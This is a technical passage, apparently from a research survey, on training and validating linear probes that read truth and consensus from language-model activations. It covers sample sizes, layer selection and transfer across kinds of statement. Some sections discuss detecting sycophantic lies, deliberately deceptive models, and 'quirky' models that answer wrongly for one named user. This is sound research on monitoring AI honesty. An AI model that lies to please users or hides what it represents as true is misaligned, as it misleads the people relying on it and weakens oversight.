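A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement. The table shows results for training conversations written from a prompt that described the kinds in the test:

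| | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Saturation point | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 to over 590 |
| AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.08–0.21 |
| Half-gain size, training on the tested kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| AUROC on kinds absent from training | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The fourth row shows that instruction-following isn't much harder to learn within one kind of conversation, but its median half-gain size over all the fitted curves was 164, compared with 22 for each of the other properties. Checkervarty attributes this to coverage, meaning how well examples of one kind substitute for examples of another. A probe trained to detect "high-stakes" chatbot conversations can also work on medical notes, but training on unjustified refusals helps much less with detecting replies that contradict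 a document.

He tested this by training probes on only one kind of example, on all kinds, and on all kinds except the tested one. Without any examples of the tested kind, high-stakes probes still achieved 95% of the improvement from the full set, while instruction probes achieved about two thirds. Differences in coverage accounted for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two properties when the conversations were generated, and 66% when they were real.

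Checkervarty also offers a rule of thumb for planning a dataset. Let K be the number of kinds and T the average AUROC on kinds absent from training. A mixed set then needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of the tested kind alone. For real instruction conversations, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule is rough: it came within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones.

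More data of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When the prompt defined instruction-following but didn't describe the kinds in the test, the AUROC of probes trained on conversations from one of the four language models fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

These numbers also leave out the separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per property that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training, so a probe trained on "10 examples" relied on hundreds more. I expect coverage to matter for truth as well, because that would explain why Liu and colleagues gained so much from new datasets and so little from extra examples. But we can't tell from Checkervarty's table how many statements a truth probe needs, let alone a consensus probe.

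An early plateau may also mean that the task is too easy. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) observes that on many datasets the words alone reveal the label, so probes reach their best performance with few examples. Its truth dataset, designed to avoid this, contains up to a million short statements about 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. Each true statement is paired with a false one that gives an answer true of someone else.

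### How many discordant statements

Since only discordant statements can show which label a probe detects, a test set of 10,000 statements with 50 discordant ones is, for this purpose, a test set of 50. For a probe that is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy on those 50 is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 64%. The probe might lean noticeably towards truth or towards consensus, and we couldn't tell.

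We can work out how many statements we need before collecting them. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. At 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, we need about 47 discordant statements to distinguish a probe that gets 70% of them right from one that guesses. We need about 194 if the probe gets 60% right, and about 780 if it gets 55% right. These are counts of independent facts, so a misconception and its negation should count as one.

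If 5% of a dataset is discordant, finding 194 discordant statements means labelling nearly 3,900, so it makes more sense to look for them deliberately. Sturgeon and colleagues' data contains 240 discordant statements for each historical character, which gives a standard error of about 3 points per character. The 15 characters have 3,600 in total, but these are less varied than that number suggests, because Herodotus, Thucydides and a generic Athenian chronicler probably share many mistaken beliefs.

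#### Discordant statements in training

Discordant statements are just as important in the training set. Suppose we compute the truth direction by averaging each of the four combinations of truth and consensus separately, as described earlier. The squared error is then

(dσ²/4) × (1/n_TB + 1/n_TD + 1/n_FB + 1/n_FD),

where the four n's are the numbers of statements in the cells. The smallest cells contribute the most. With d = 4,096, σ = 1 and Δ = 6 again, a balanced set of 1,000 statements gives a cosine of 0.83 with the underlying truth direction. The set in which only 50 of 1,000 are discordant gives 0.54, no better than a balanced set of 190. The same holds for the consensus direction, if its Δ is also 6.

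If the training data has no discordant statements, adding more data doesn't help. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem with models trained to deceive. In contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the intended answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those contexts can't separate the two. The paper recommends training the probe on deceptive contexts too, where the two answers differ.

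#### Comparing two probes

We often want to know whether one probe is better than another, for instance whether a truth probe beats a consensus probe at predicting truth. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the statements that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If the truth probe alone is right on 30 statements and the consensus probe alone is right on 15, the test statistic is

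(30 − 15)²/(30 + 15) = 5,

which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. On ordinary facts, good probes for truth and for consensus rarely disagree, so even a large test set may contain too few informative statements.

Zhu and colleagues estimate statistical power by repeatedly drawing smaller test sets from the available data and counting how often the result is significant. In one comparison, probes on two language representations differed in accuracy by around three to five percentage points. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference reliably, but 4,096 were enough.

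Their formula for the size of the training set is less useful. It depends on the number of possible probes. A probe with D weights and an offset has D + 1 parameters, each of which can take 2³² values, so there are 2^(32(D+1)) possible probes. Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × (D + 1), which is vastly smaller. For D = 768, correcting this makes the recommended training sets about 350 times larger. The recommendations were already in the tens of thousands or more, so the corrected ones would be far too large to be practical, and a learning curve is a better guide.

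### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve shows a probe's performance against the number of training examples. For truth and consensus, one curve isn't enough, because the total number of statements, the number of datasets and the number of discordant statements can each limit performance. The following procedure separates them:

1. Set aside a test set with all four combinations of truth and consensus in every kind of statement, for example misconceptions about medicine, physics and history. Keep all versions of a fact on the same side of the split. Use a separate validation set to choose settings such as the penalty, and include its labels when reporting how many the probe needed.
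2. Choose training sizes that roughly double, such as 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, with equal numbers from the four cells.
3. At each size, draw about eight random samples and fit a truth probe and a consensus probe to each. Record the AUROC separately for concordant and discordant test statements. Where there is enough data for samples that don't overlap, also record the cosine between probes for the same label.
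4. Repeat the fits with shuffled labels, including the version that shuffles truth labels separately among believed and disbelieved statements.
5. To measure the effect of variety, keep the total at 320 and change the number of datasets: 320 statements from one dataset, 160 from each of two, 80 from each of four, and so on. Rotate which datasets are included, because some are more useful than others.
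6. For each kind of statement, draw three curves as Checkervarty did: training on that kind only, on all kinds, and on all kinds except that one.

If the curve for one kind of statement rises quickly when we train on that kind but stays low when we leave it out, we need more statements of that kind. If performance improves with the number of datasets while the total number of statements stays fixed, adding new datasets is better than enlarging existing ones. With eight samples per size, Checkervarty's estimates of the gain from one size to the next had standard errors of 0.005 to 0.01, so AUROC differences that small could easily be noise.

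The AUROC on discordant statements can keep rising after the AUROC on concordant ones has levelled off. If it does, stopping early would leave a probe that still partly relies on the wrong label. The cosine between separately trained probes will often be the last to level off. Until then, the probe may classify statements well enough, but we shouldn't draw conclusions from the angle between its direction and another without correcting for noise.

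## Which layer to read

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so one set of statements gives 80 possible truth probes and 80 possible consensus probes. The final layer's activations mainly serve to predict the next token. In the first few layers, the activations at the full stop contain little information about the rest of the sentence. That leaves dozens of layers in between, and a probe on some of them can score almost perfectly while detecting something other than truth.

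### Finding the layers a model uses

Activation patching tests which activations affect a model's answer. Marks and Tegmark used it to choose a layer in the experiment described earlier, where they replaced activations for a false sentence about Chicago with those from a true one about Toronto. Each was the last sentence in its prompt before the closing words "This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time, for every token and layer, and let the model compute the rest as usual. Each time, they recorded the log probability of "TRUE" as the next word minus that of "FALSE". The higher this difference, the more the replaced activation affects the answer.

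In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing activations had an effect in three groups. The first was over the city's name and probably encodes which city it is. The second was over the statement's last word and full stop, and the third was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for truth in the second group. They read the full stop at layer 15 of 40, the last layer where replacing its activation still had an effect. After that layer, the later tokens have presumably already received the relevant information from the full stop.

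Patching is the only method here that tests whether the model uses the information, but each result applies to only one kind of statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for Spanish vocabulary. Information can also remain readable after the model has stopped using it, so the layer found by patching may not be the one where a probe works best. The exact choice mattered little for Marks and Tegmark, because their plots looked similar over a wide range of middle layers.

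The same method could locate consensus. The prompt would end in "Most people believe this:", and both statements would be false, such as "Bats are blind" and "Bats are deaf". If a survey confirmed that most people accept the first and reject the second, the statements would differ in consensus but not in truth, so truth couldn't explain any effect of the swap.

### Measuring how far apart the classes are

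A cheaper method is to calculate, at each layer, how far apart true and false statements are compared with how much each class varies. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, chose their layer this way. The ratio is

R = (‖μ₁ − μ‖² + ‖μ₀ − μ‖²) / (V₁ + V₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of true and false statements, μ is the overall average, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances within each class, added up over all coordinates. We calculate R for every layer and take the layer where it is highest.

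R can be computed without a probe, but it includes variation that a probe could ignore. In the earlier example, with 4,096 coordinates, a variance of 1 in each, and class averages 6 apart, each class average is 3 from the overall average. R is therefore (9 + 9)/8,192, or about 0.002, although the best linear probe would classify 99.9% of statements correctly. If the next layer had the same gap but twice as much variance in directions unrelated to truth, R would fall by half, though the best probe would do just as well.

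Most researchers instead train a probe at every layer and compare accuracy or AUROC on held-out statements of the same kind. This measures what we want the probe to do, but on easy datasets many layers score close to 100%, and the differences are too small to guide the choice of layer.

### A perfect score at the wrong layer

Poulis and colleagues showed in April 2026 that a near-perfect score can be misleading. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements. Three sets required recalling facts and consisted of simple statements about cities, their negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and". Three required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The last three were sums with one, two or three operations.

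From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on new simple facts. But on negated facts, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they scored almost every false statement higher than the true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on negated facts too. Testing only on simple facts would have given no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 6.

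For simple facts, probe directions differed between early layers but were fairly similar across late layers. This suggests that a stable truth direction forms about halfway through the model.

Sums became readable later than facts. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-step sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new sums. Counting over five cities also became readable late, and its AUROC reached only about 0.8. Counting over two cities followed the same pattern as simple facts, probably because the model can check whether both cities are in the country without counting. The AUROC dropped with three cities and changed little for longer lists.

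Probes didn't transfer well to harder tasks in either group. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums. So the best layer for cities may be a poor choice for a misconception that takes some reasoning to reject.

These results may partly reflect what the models can do rather than where they represent truth. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the counting questions, and if they couldn't, no layer would contain the answer. Harder statements were also longer. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a larger model might finish the same sums proportionally earlier in its layers.

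### Two directions for truth

Bürger and colleagues give a fairly simple explanation for the reversal on negated facts. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions, one that works the same way whether or not a statement contains "not" and another that reverses with negation. The second direction scores true statements higher than false ones when the statements are affirmative, and lower when they are negated. In a companion post to *Truth is Universal*, they report the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

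We can calculate both directions from four averages, as Vicidomini does in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). Let a be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative ones, and let n be the same difference for negated statements. The general direction g and the polarity-dependent direction p are

g = (a + n)/2 and p = (a − n)/2,

so a = g + p and n = g − p. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction g + p. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is then

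(g + p)·(g − p) = ‖g‖² − ‖p‖².

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than p, and reverses if p is longer than g.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse its labels on negated ones, and it did. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. They conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

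The same formula fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. If g and p are at right angles, the cosine between a and n is (‖g‖² − ‖p‖²)/(‖g‖² + ‖p‖²), which is negative when g is shorter than p, zero when they are equal in length, and positive when g is longer. In their plots, the directions separating true from false statements in cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same.

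Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention an associated pair, so a probe for association would be right about the first and wrong about the second. This fits better than sentence polarity, which Poulis and colleagues say the early probes capture. Polarity can't be the whole explanation because a probe that only detected "not" would give all negated statements similar scores, for an AUROC of about 0.5 rather than 0.

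Popular misconceptions, like simple facts, tend to link things that people often mention together, such as bats and blindness. A probe that detects only this association could therefore appear to detect truth when tested on simple facts and consensus when tested on misconceptions. Testing on negated statements exposes this error, because negating a misconception reverses whether people believe it but leaves the association in place. But this test can't separate truth from consensus, since negation normally reverses both.

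Reading a middle layer does not always prevent the reversal. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini chose layer 14 of 28 because it worked well on affirmative statements. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, calculated at the same layer from both kinds of statement, reached 0.954 on negated facts. So including equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training set can matter more than moving to another layer.

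### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Negation is only one way in which new statements can differ from the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out validation covers more of them: we train on all datasets but one, test on the one left out, and average the AUROC over the choices. Sturgeon and colleagues did this at every layer with four of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B, they report these averages:

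| Layer | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.841 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.700 |

They chose layer 30 because it had the highest AUROC in this range, and describe the full curve as "broad rather than sharply peaked". The curve is broad in that truth is readable well above chance at all eight layers, and layer 18 does nearly as well as layer 30. But the AUROC falls by 0.15 between layers 30 and 32, from the highest value in the table to the lowest.

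Such a large drop is hard to explain by sampling error. If the 1,600 test statements were divided evenly among the four datasets, the sampling error in each average would be only about 0.01. More likely, the probe's direction shifts between layers in a way that suits some datasets and not others. AUROC may have fallen by 0.6 on one dataset, which would mean the probe reversed on it, or by 0.15 on all four. The average is the same either way, so it is worth reporting the result for each dataset and paying attention to the lowest.

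Sturgeon and colleagues found that AUROC rose and then stayed high through the late layers when they used ordinary cross-validation, in which the training and test statements come from the same datasets. Leaving out whole datasets revealed differences between layers on unfamiliar statements that ordinary cross-validation did not show, which is a good reason to prefer it.

The uneven curve barely weakens their main result about role-playing, which had the same sign at all eight layers. A bigger problem, mentioned earlier, is that a raw-text probe at layer 30 fails on statements in a chat format, so they also used layer 56. Validation statements should be in the same format as the text we plan to use the probe on.

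### When the model's answer is wrong

A truth probe is most useful when the model gives a wrong answer but represents the correct one internally. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues studied this with the "quirky" models mentioned earlier, which make systematic errors when the prompt names Bob but answer correctly when it names Alice. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 quirky models. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so for 12 + 25 he accepts 47 instead of 37.

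On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn either. Which one it learned depended largely on the layer. When Mallen and colleagues applied the probes to Bob's prompts, those from middle layers usually still matched the correct answer. Probes from later layers were less predictable, and some matched Bob's answer instead.

For addition, a middle layer would hold the correct answer because the model has to work out 37, or something close to it, before it can recognise 47 as the sum with its first digit raised. Later layers then turn this into Bob's answer. This explanation doesn't cover every dataset. For example, Bob judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by its longitude, which doesn't require the correct answer. The training changed the models only slightly, so the original computation of the correct answer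 may have stayed in place.

The late layers still represent the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but the direction for it on Alice's prompts no longer works on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's own prompts, using the correct answers as labels. At the final layer, these probes had an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

To avoid the late layers, Mallen and colleagues read the earliest informative layer. A layer counts as informative if

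AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5),

where both AUROCs come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for instance, we would take the first layer that reaches 0.88. With this rule, their best method (logistic regression on activations from a pair of opposite answers) recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When they trained the probe on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%. The average AUROC on the hard questions was 0.53 for following Bob and 0.87 for a probe trained on Alice's, so 75% corresponds to about 0.79.

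The rule can fail badly on simple facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer with a near-perfect score on cities is layer 4, where the probe reverses on negated statements. To use the earliest informative layer, we should measure AUROC on kinds of statements absent from the training data, including negations.

It is also unclear how closely the quirky models resemble an ordinary model that repeats a popular misconception. Mallen and colleagues made sure each quirky model had learned both answers, but an ordinary model may never have learned the correct one, in which case no layer will contain it.

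#### Adding context to the prompt

In middle layers, truth directions also seem to depend least on the rest of the prompt. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) gave four models a statement and told them to support or refute it, with or without a relevant passage. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true response, then measured the angle between the differences with and without the passage.

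The angle was close to 90° in early layers and then fell sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the fall started around layer 9 and the angle was lowest near layer 15. In two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the fall started at layers 14 to 16 and ended at layers 20 to 25. After that the angle mostly stayed level, but in three of the models it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

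The late rise resembles the pattern in the quirky models, where directions from different contexts also diverged in later layers. However, Adarsh and colleagues told the models which side to take, so their vectors partly reflect the response the model is about to give. They also measured the angle for each statement separately and then averaged the angles. Noise in each vector pushes such angles towards 90°, so some of the early phase may only reflect a weak signal in those layers.

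### The best of many layers

The earlier tests with shuffled labels showed that the best of many layers can score well above 0.5 by chance. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and we test it on 45 true and 45 false statements. Its AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.06. If we tested 29 such probes independently and kept the best, its AUROC would average about 0.62.

Vicidomini measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers plus the token vectors that enter the first one. Vicidomini used 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted the activation of one sentence in each pair from that of the other. The probe was the direction along which these differences were largest. It performed best at layer 16, with a held-out AUROC of 0.938.

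The permutation test then went as follows:

1. Swap the labels "true" and "false" within randomly chosen pairs, so that the labels no longer contain any information.
2. Repeat the whole analysis, including the search over all 29 layers, and record the highest AUROC.
3. Do this 200 times and compare the results with the original 0.938.

With random labels, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of repetitions. This average is lower than the 0.62 for independent probes, presumably because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so make similar errors. None of the 200 repetitions reached 0.938, which gives a p-value of (1 + 0)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005.

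Repeating the search in the second step makes the comparison fair, but 0.938 is still a biased estimate because it is the highest of 29 results. To get an unbiased estimate, we need to choose the layer on one set of statements and test the probe on another.

The best layer varies between models, so copying a layer from another model doesn't solve the problem. Vicidomini repeated the search in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using a larger set of facts. The best layer ranged from 36% of the way through the model (layer 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B) to 63% (layer 20 of 32 in one of IBM's Granite models). Combining layers didn't help much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC of classifiers that used information from every layer ranged from 0.015 below that of the best single layer to 0.019 above it.

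The search over layers also checks the data. Before the first layer, the vector for a full stop contains no information about the sentence, so a probe there should have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any other value means that the final token itself differs between the classes. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and probed the last word instead, the AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models.

### The best layer for consensus

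Nobody seems to have published a comparison of layers for a probe trained on a population's measured beliefs. The closest result is from Sturgeon and colleagues, whose probe for falsehoods that a historical character would have accepted reached 95% accuracy, but they report only that figure, not the accuracy for each layer.

The best layer for reading consensus could plausibly be early or late. If consensus mostly reflects which things people mention together, early layers may be enough. If the model has to work out what a particular group at a particular time would think, consensus may only become readable later, as sums do. The best layer may also depend on the statements, since common misconceptions about animals and Victorian theories of light probably require different amounts of processing.

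One result counts slightly against the idea that early truth probes are really consensus probes. When the model wasn't playing a character, Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe gave accepted and rejected falsehoods nearly the same average score throughout the layers. But those statements were about what people believed in the past, and a probe's scores could be unrelated to Victorian beliefs and still depend on what people believe today.

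### Choosing a layer with nested validation

Nested validation keeps the choice of layer separate from the final test. Suppose we have six kinds of statement, such as misconceptions about medicine, physics and history, each with all four combinations of truth and consensus and with equal numbers of negated statements. Then we can proceed as follows:

1. Set one kind aside as the test set.
2. Among the other five, leave out one at a time and train a truth probe on the remaining four at every layer. Standardise the activations at each layer first, because they usually grow with depth and the same penalty would otherwise be weaker in later layers.
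3. On the kind left out, record the AUROC separately for affirmative, negated, concordant and discordant statements.
4. For each layer, take the lowest of these AUROCs over all five rounds, then average it with the values for the two neighbouring layers. This avoids choosing a layer that does well only by chance.
5. Choose the earliest layer that meets Mallen and colleagues' 95% rule on this measure. If no layer is clearly above 0.5, report that instead of choosing one.
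6. Train the probe again at that layer on all five kinds, and test it once on the kind set aside in the first step.
7. Repeat with each of the other kinds as the test set. Report the average result, the lowest result and the six layers chosen.

If the six layers are close together, such as 28 to 32, we can train a final probe on all the data at one of them. If they are spread out, such as from 12 to 70, no single layer suits every kind of statement, and the average combines six quite different probes.

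For a significance test, we should shuffle the truth labels separately among believed and disbelieved statements and repeat all seven steps. In a model with 80 layers, one run takes 6 × 5 × 80 = 2,400 fits, so 200 repetitions take 480,000. This is practical with mass-mean probes because they only require averages. Testing every fifth layer reduces the total to 96,000 fits, but AUROC can change a lot within two layers, as it does between layers 30 and 32 of Llama 3.3 70B.

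The consensus probe needs its own layer search, using consensus labels, and its best layer may differ from the truth probe's. That is fine if we only want to use the probes as classifiers. To compare their directions, we should fit both at the same layer and repeat the comparison at several layers. Truth directions fitted to the same statements can differ between layers, so a low cosine similarity between a truth probe at layer 16 and a consensus probe at layer 24 might only reflect the difference in depth.

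## Whether a probe works on new kinds of statement

A truth probe is most useful on statements that nobody has labelled, and those rarely resemble its training data. To find out how far probes reach, researchers train one on each kind of statement, test it on every kind, and put the AUROCs in a transfer table. The numbers in this small one are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on misconceptions |
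|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Misconceptions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The diagonal entries, which range from 0.99 down to 0.70, are for probes trained and tested on different statements of the same kind. They show how well a linear probe can do with the right examples, so they are a sensible baseline for the rest of each column. The arithmetic probe is at chance on misconceptions, but even a probe trained on misconceptions only reaches 0.70. Part of the problem is that the activations don't separate true from false very well for these statements, and training on other kinds of statement is unlikely to fix that.

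The 0.30 in the top right corner means that a true statement outscores a false one in only 30% of pairs. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.70, so the probe has learned something relevant to misconceptions. But knowing to reverse it would require labels for some misconceptions, and the reversed probe would score 0.01 on cities.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built a transfer table for Llama 3.3 70B, starting with five kinds of truth:

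- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, where the description of an action is followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements for each of the first four kinds. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and the probes also worked well on each other's kinds. The definitional probe, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical statements.

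The first of two lying datasets covers sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise (e.g. a Stanford physics professor) who believed a particular answer was right. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases, and these count as lies. Each lie has a control with the same question and biography, in which the user favours the answer the model originally gave. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe has to detect whether it would have answered differently on its own.

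In the second dataset, the user asks for falsehoods with the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because they violate the request, which reverses the usual labels. A probe that detects literal truth should therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that detects whether a statement fits the request should have an AUROC near 1.

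Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of around 0.55 on both lying datasets, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe trained on the dataset where users expect falsehoods had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This is below 0.5 because it was trained to score false statements higher, and that partly carried over to ordinary statements. With its training labels reversed, the AUROC would be about 0.72.

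A single probe trained on all the data, including both lying datasets, did about as well on each kind of statement as the probe trained on that kind alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that probes transferred poorly because their training sets were too narrow, and that models contain truth directions ranging from very general to very specific.

The general direction probably doesn't represent literal truth, though. The joint probe has to score true statements higher in ordinary contexts and lower after the prompt about a dishonest person. A weighted sum can't reverse the effect of one feature depending on the value of another, so the activations must already contain something closer to "this is an appropriate thing to say here".

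The sycophancy result is also ambiguous. A professor's confident opinion is evidence, so the model may sometimes have accepted the answer rather than lied about it. The model switched answers more often when its first answer was wrong or low in confidence, which fits this explanation. Results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the first answer had been correct, but a model can also be persuaded that a correct answer is wrong. If the model represents the new answer as true, a truth probe should not flag it.

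#### Base models and chat models

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which was trained to continue text. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves the model's internal representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

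The drop is consistent across the Llama models, but two pairs of Qwen models showed reduced similarity only when the penalty on the probe's weights was 10,000 times stronger. The analysis doesn't test whether the change in the activations causes sycophantic behaviour. A truth probe that works well on a base model may not work as well on the chat model made from it.

### Predicting whether the model's own answer is right

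Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They gave three models questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The models wrote their own answers, a language model graded them, and a probe was trained to predict the grades. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, but a layer at 75% depth gave similar results.

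Probes transferred between three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA) but mostly failed elsewhere, with biology and arithmetic especially isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues describe this as nearly orthogonal, which is too strong, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, far more overlap than random directions would have.

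They also fitted sparse probes, which give most coordinates zero weight, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different coordinates. The overlap was usually below 15%, compared with over 30% between TriviaQA and NQ. This is weak evidence of different directions, because when several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe may use any one of them.

The stronger evidence comes from leaving out whole tasks. Probes trained on six tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A weighted combination of the six tasks' probes also did clearly worse, even though the search for the best weights used labels from the seventh task. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a component that chooses between them, did no better than a linear probe.

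Poor transfer also makes it hard to set a cut-off. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task left out of training. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average. Their most cautious calibration method reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

#### Why this is a different task

Ying and colleagues mostly gave the model a finished statement and used a probe to predict whether it was true. Azizian and colleagues instead probed activations from answers the model had chosen itself, which changes what a probe can learn.

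Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, and a probe that perfectly read what the model represents as true would score that answer as true. To predict mistakes like this, a probe has to use other clues, such as how unsure the model was or whether it often gets that type of question wrong. These clues probably differ between trivia and arithmetic, which would help explain why the probes differ too. A model's own mistakes are also a biased sample of false statements, because the model usually avoids answers that it represents as false.

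A probe trained only on simple statements can still help separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, though far from reliably. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as animals, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. They then applied them to 20 answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written for each TriviaQA question. Of all the answers, 55.29% were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply that it kept 93% of the correct answers and removed about 36% of the wrong ones.

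Bao and colleagues' probes also worked, to varying degrees, on statements joined by "and" or "or", on multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU, and on questions about a passage in the prompt. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU. Wrong answers among the examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer rather than to how truthful the prompt is overall.

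Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers to check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. The AUROC of their four types of probe fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

More capable models gave more consistent results. Probes trained on affirmative statements scored above chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on the negated versions for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low bar, and the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between models. For the 8B model, Bao and colleagues used layer 12, where later work found that the direction that reverses with negation is still strong. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

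Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found low cosines between directions from different datasets, even for answers the model hadn't chosen itself. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, using 50 questions per dataset. In two small models, the cosines between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were below 0.15 in absolute value. Noise from the small samples may partly explain this. The science direction still worked on related exam subjects, where choosing answers with it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, but it failed on TruthfulQA.

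Unlike the school science questions, TruthfulQA has many wrong answers that are widely believed. A direction that partly tracks consensus would therefore work on the science questions and fail on TruthfulQA. Other differences between the datasets could cause the same failure, so failing on TruthfulQA doesn't show that a direction tracks consensus.

### Unfamiliar wording and invented facts

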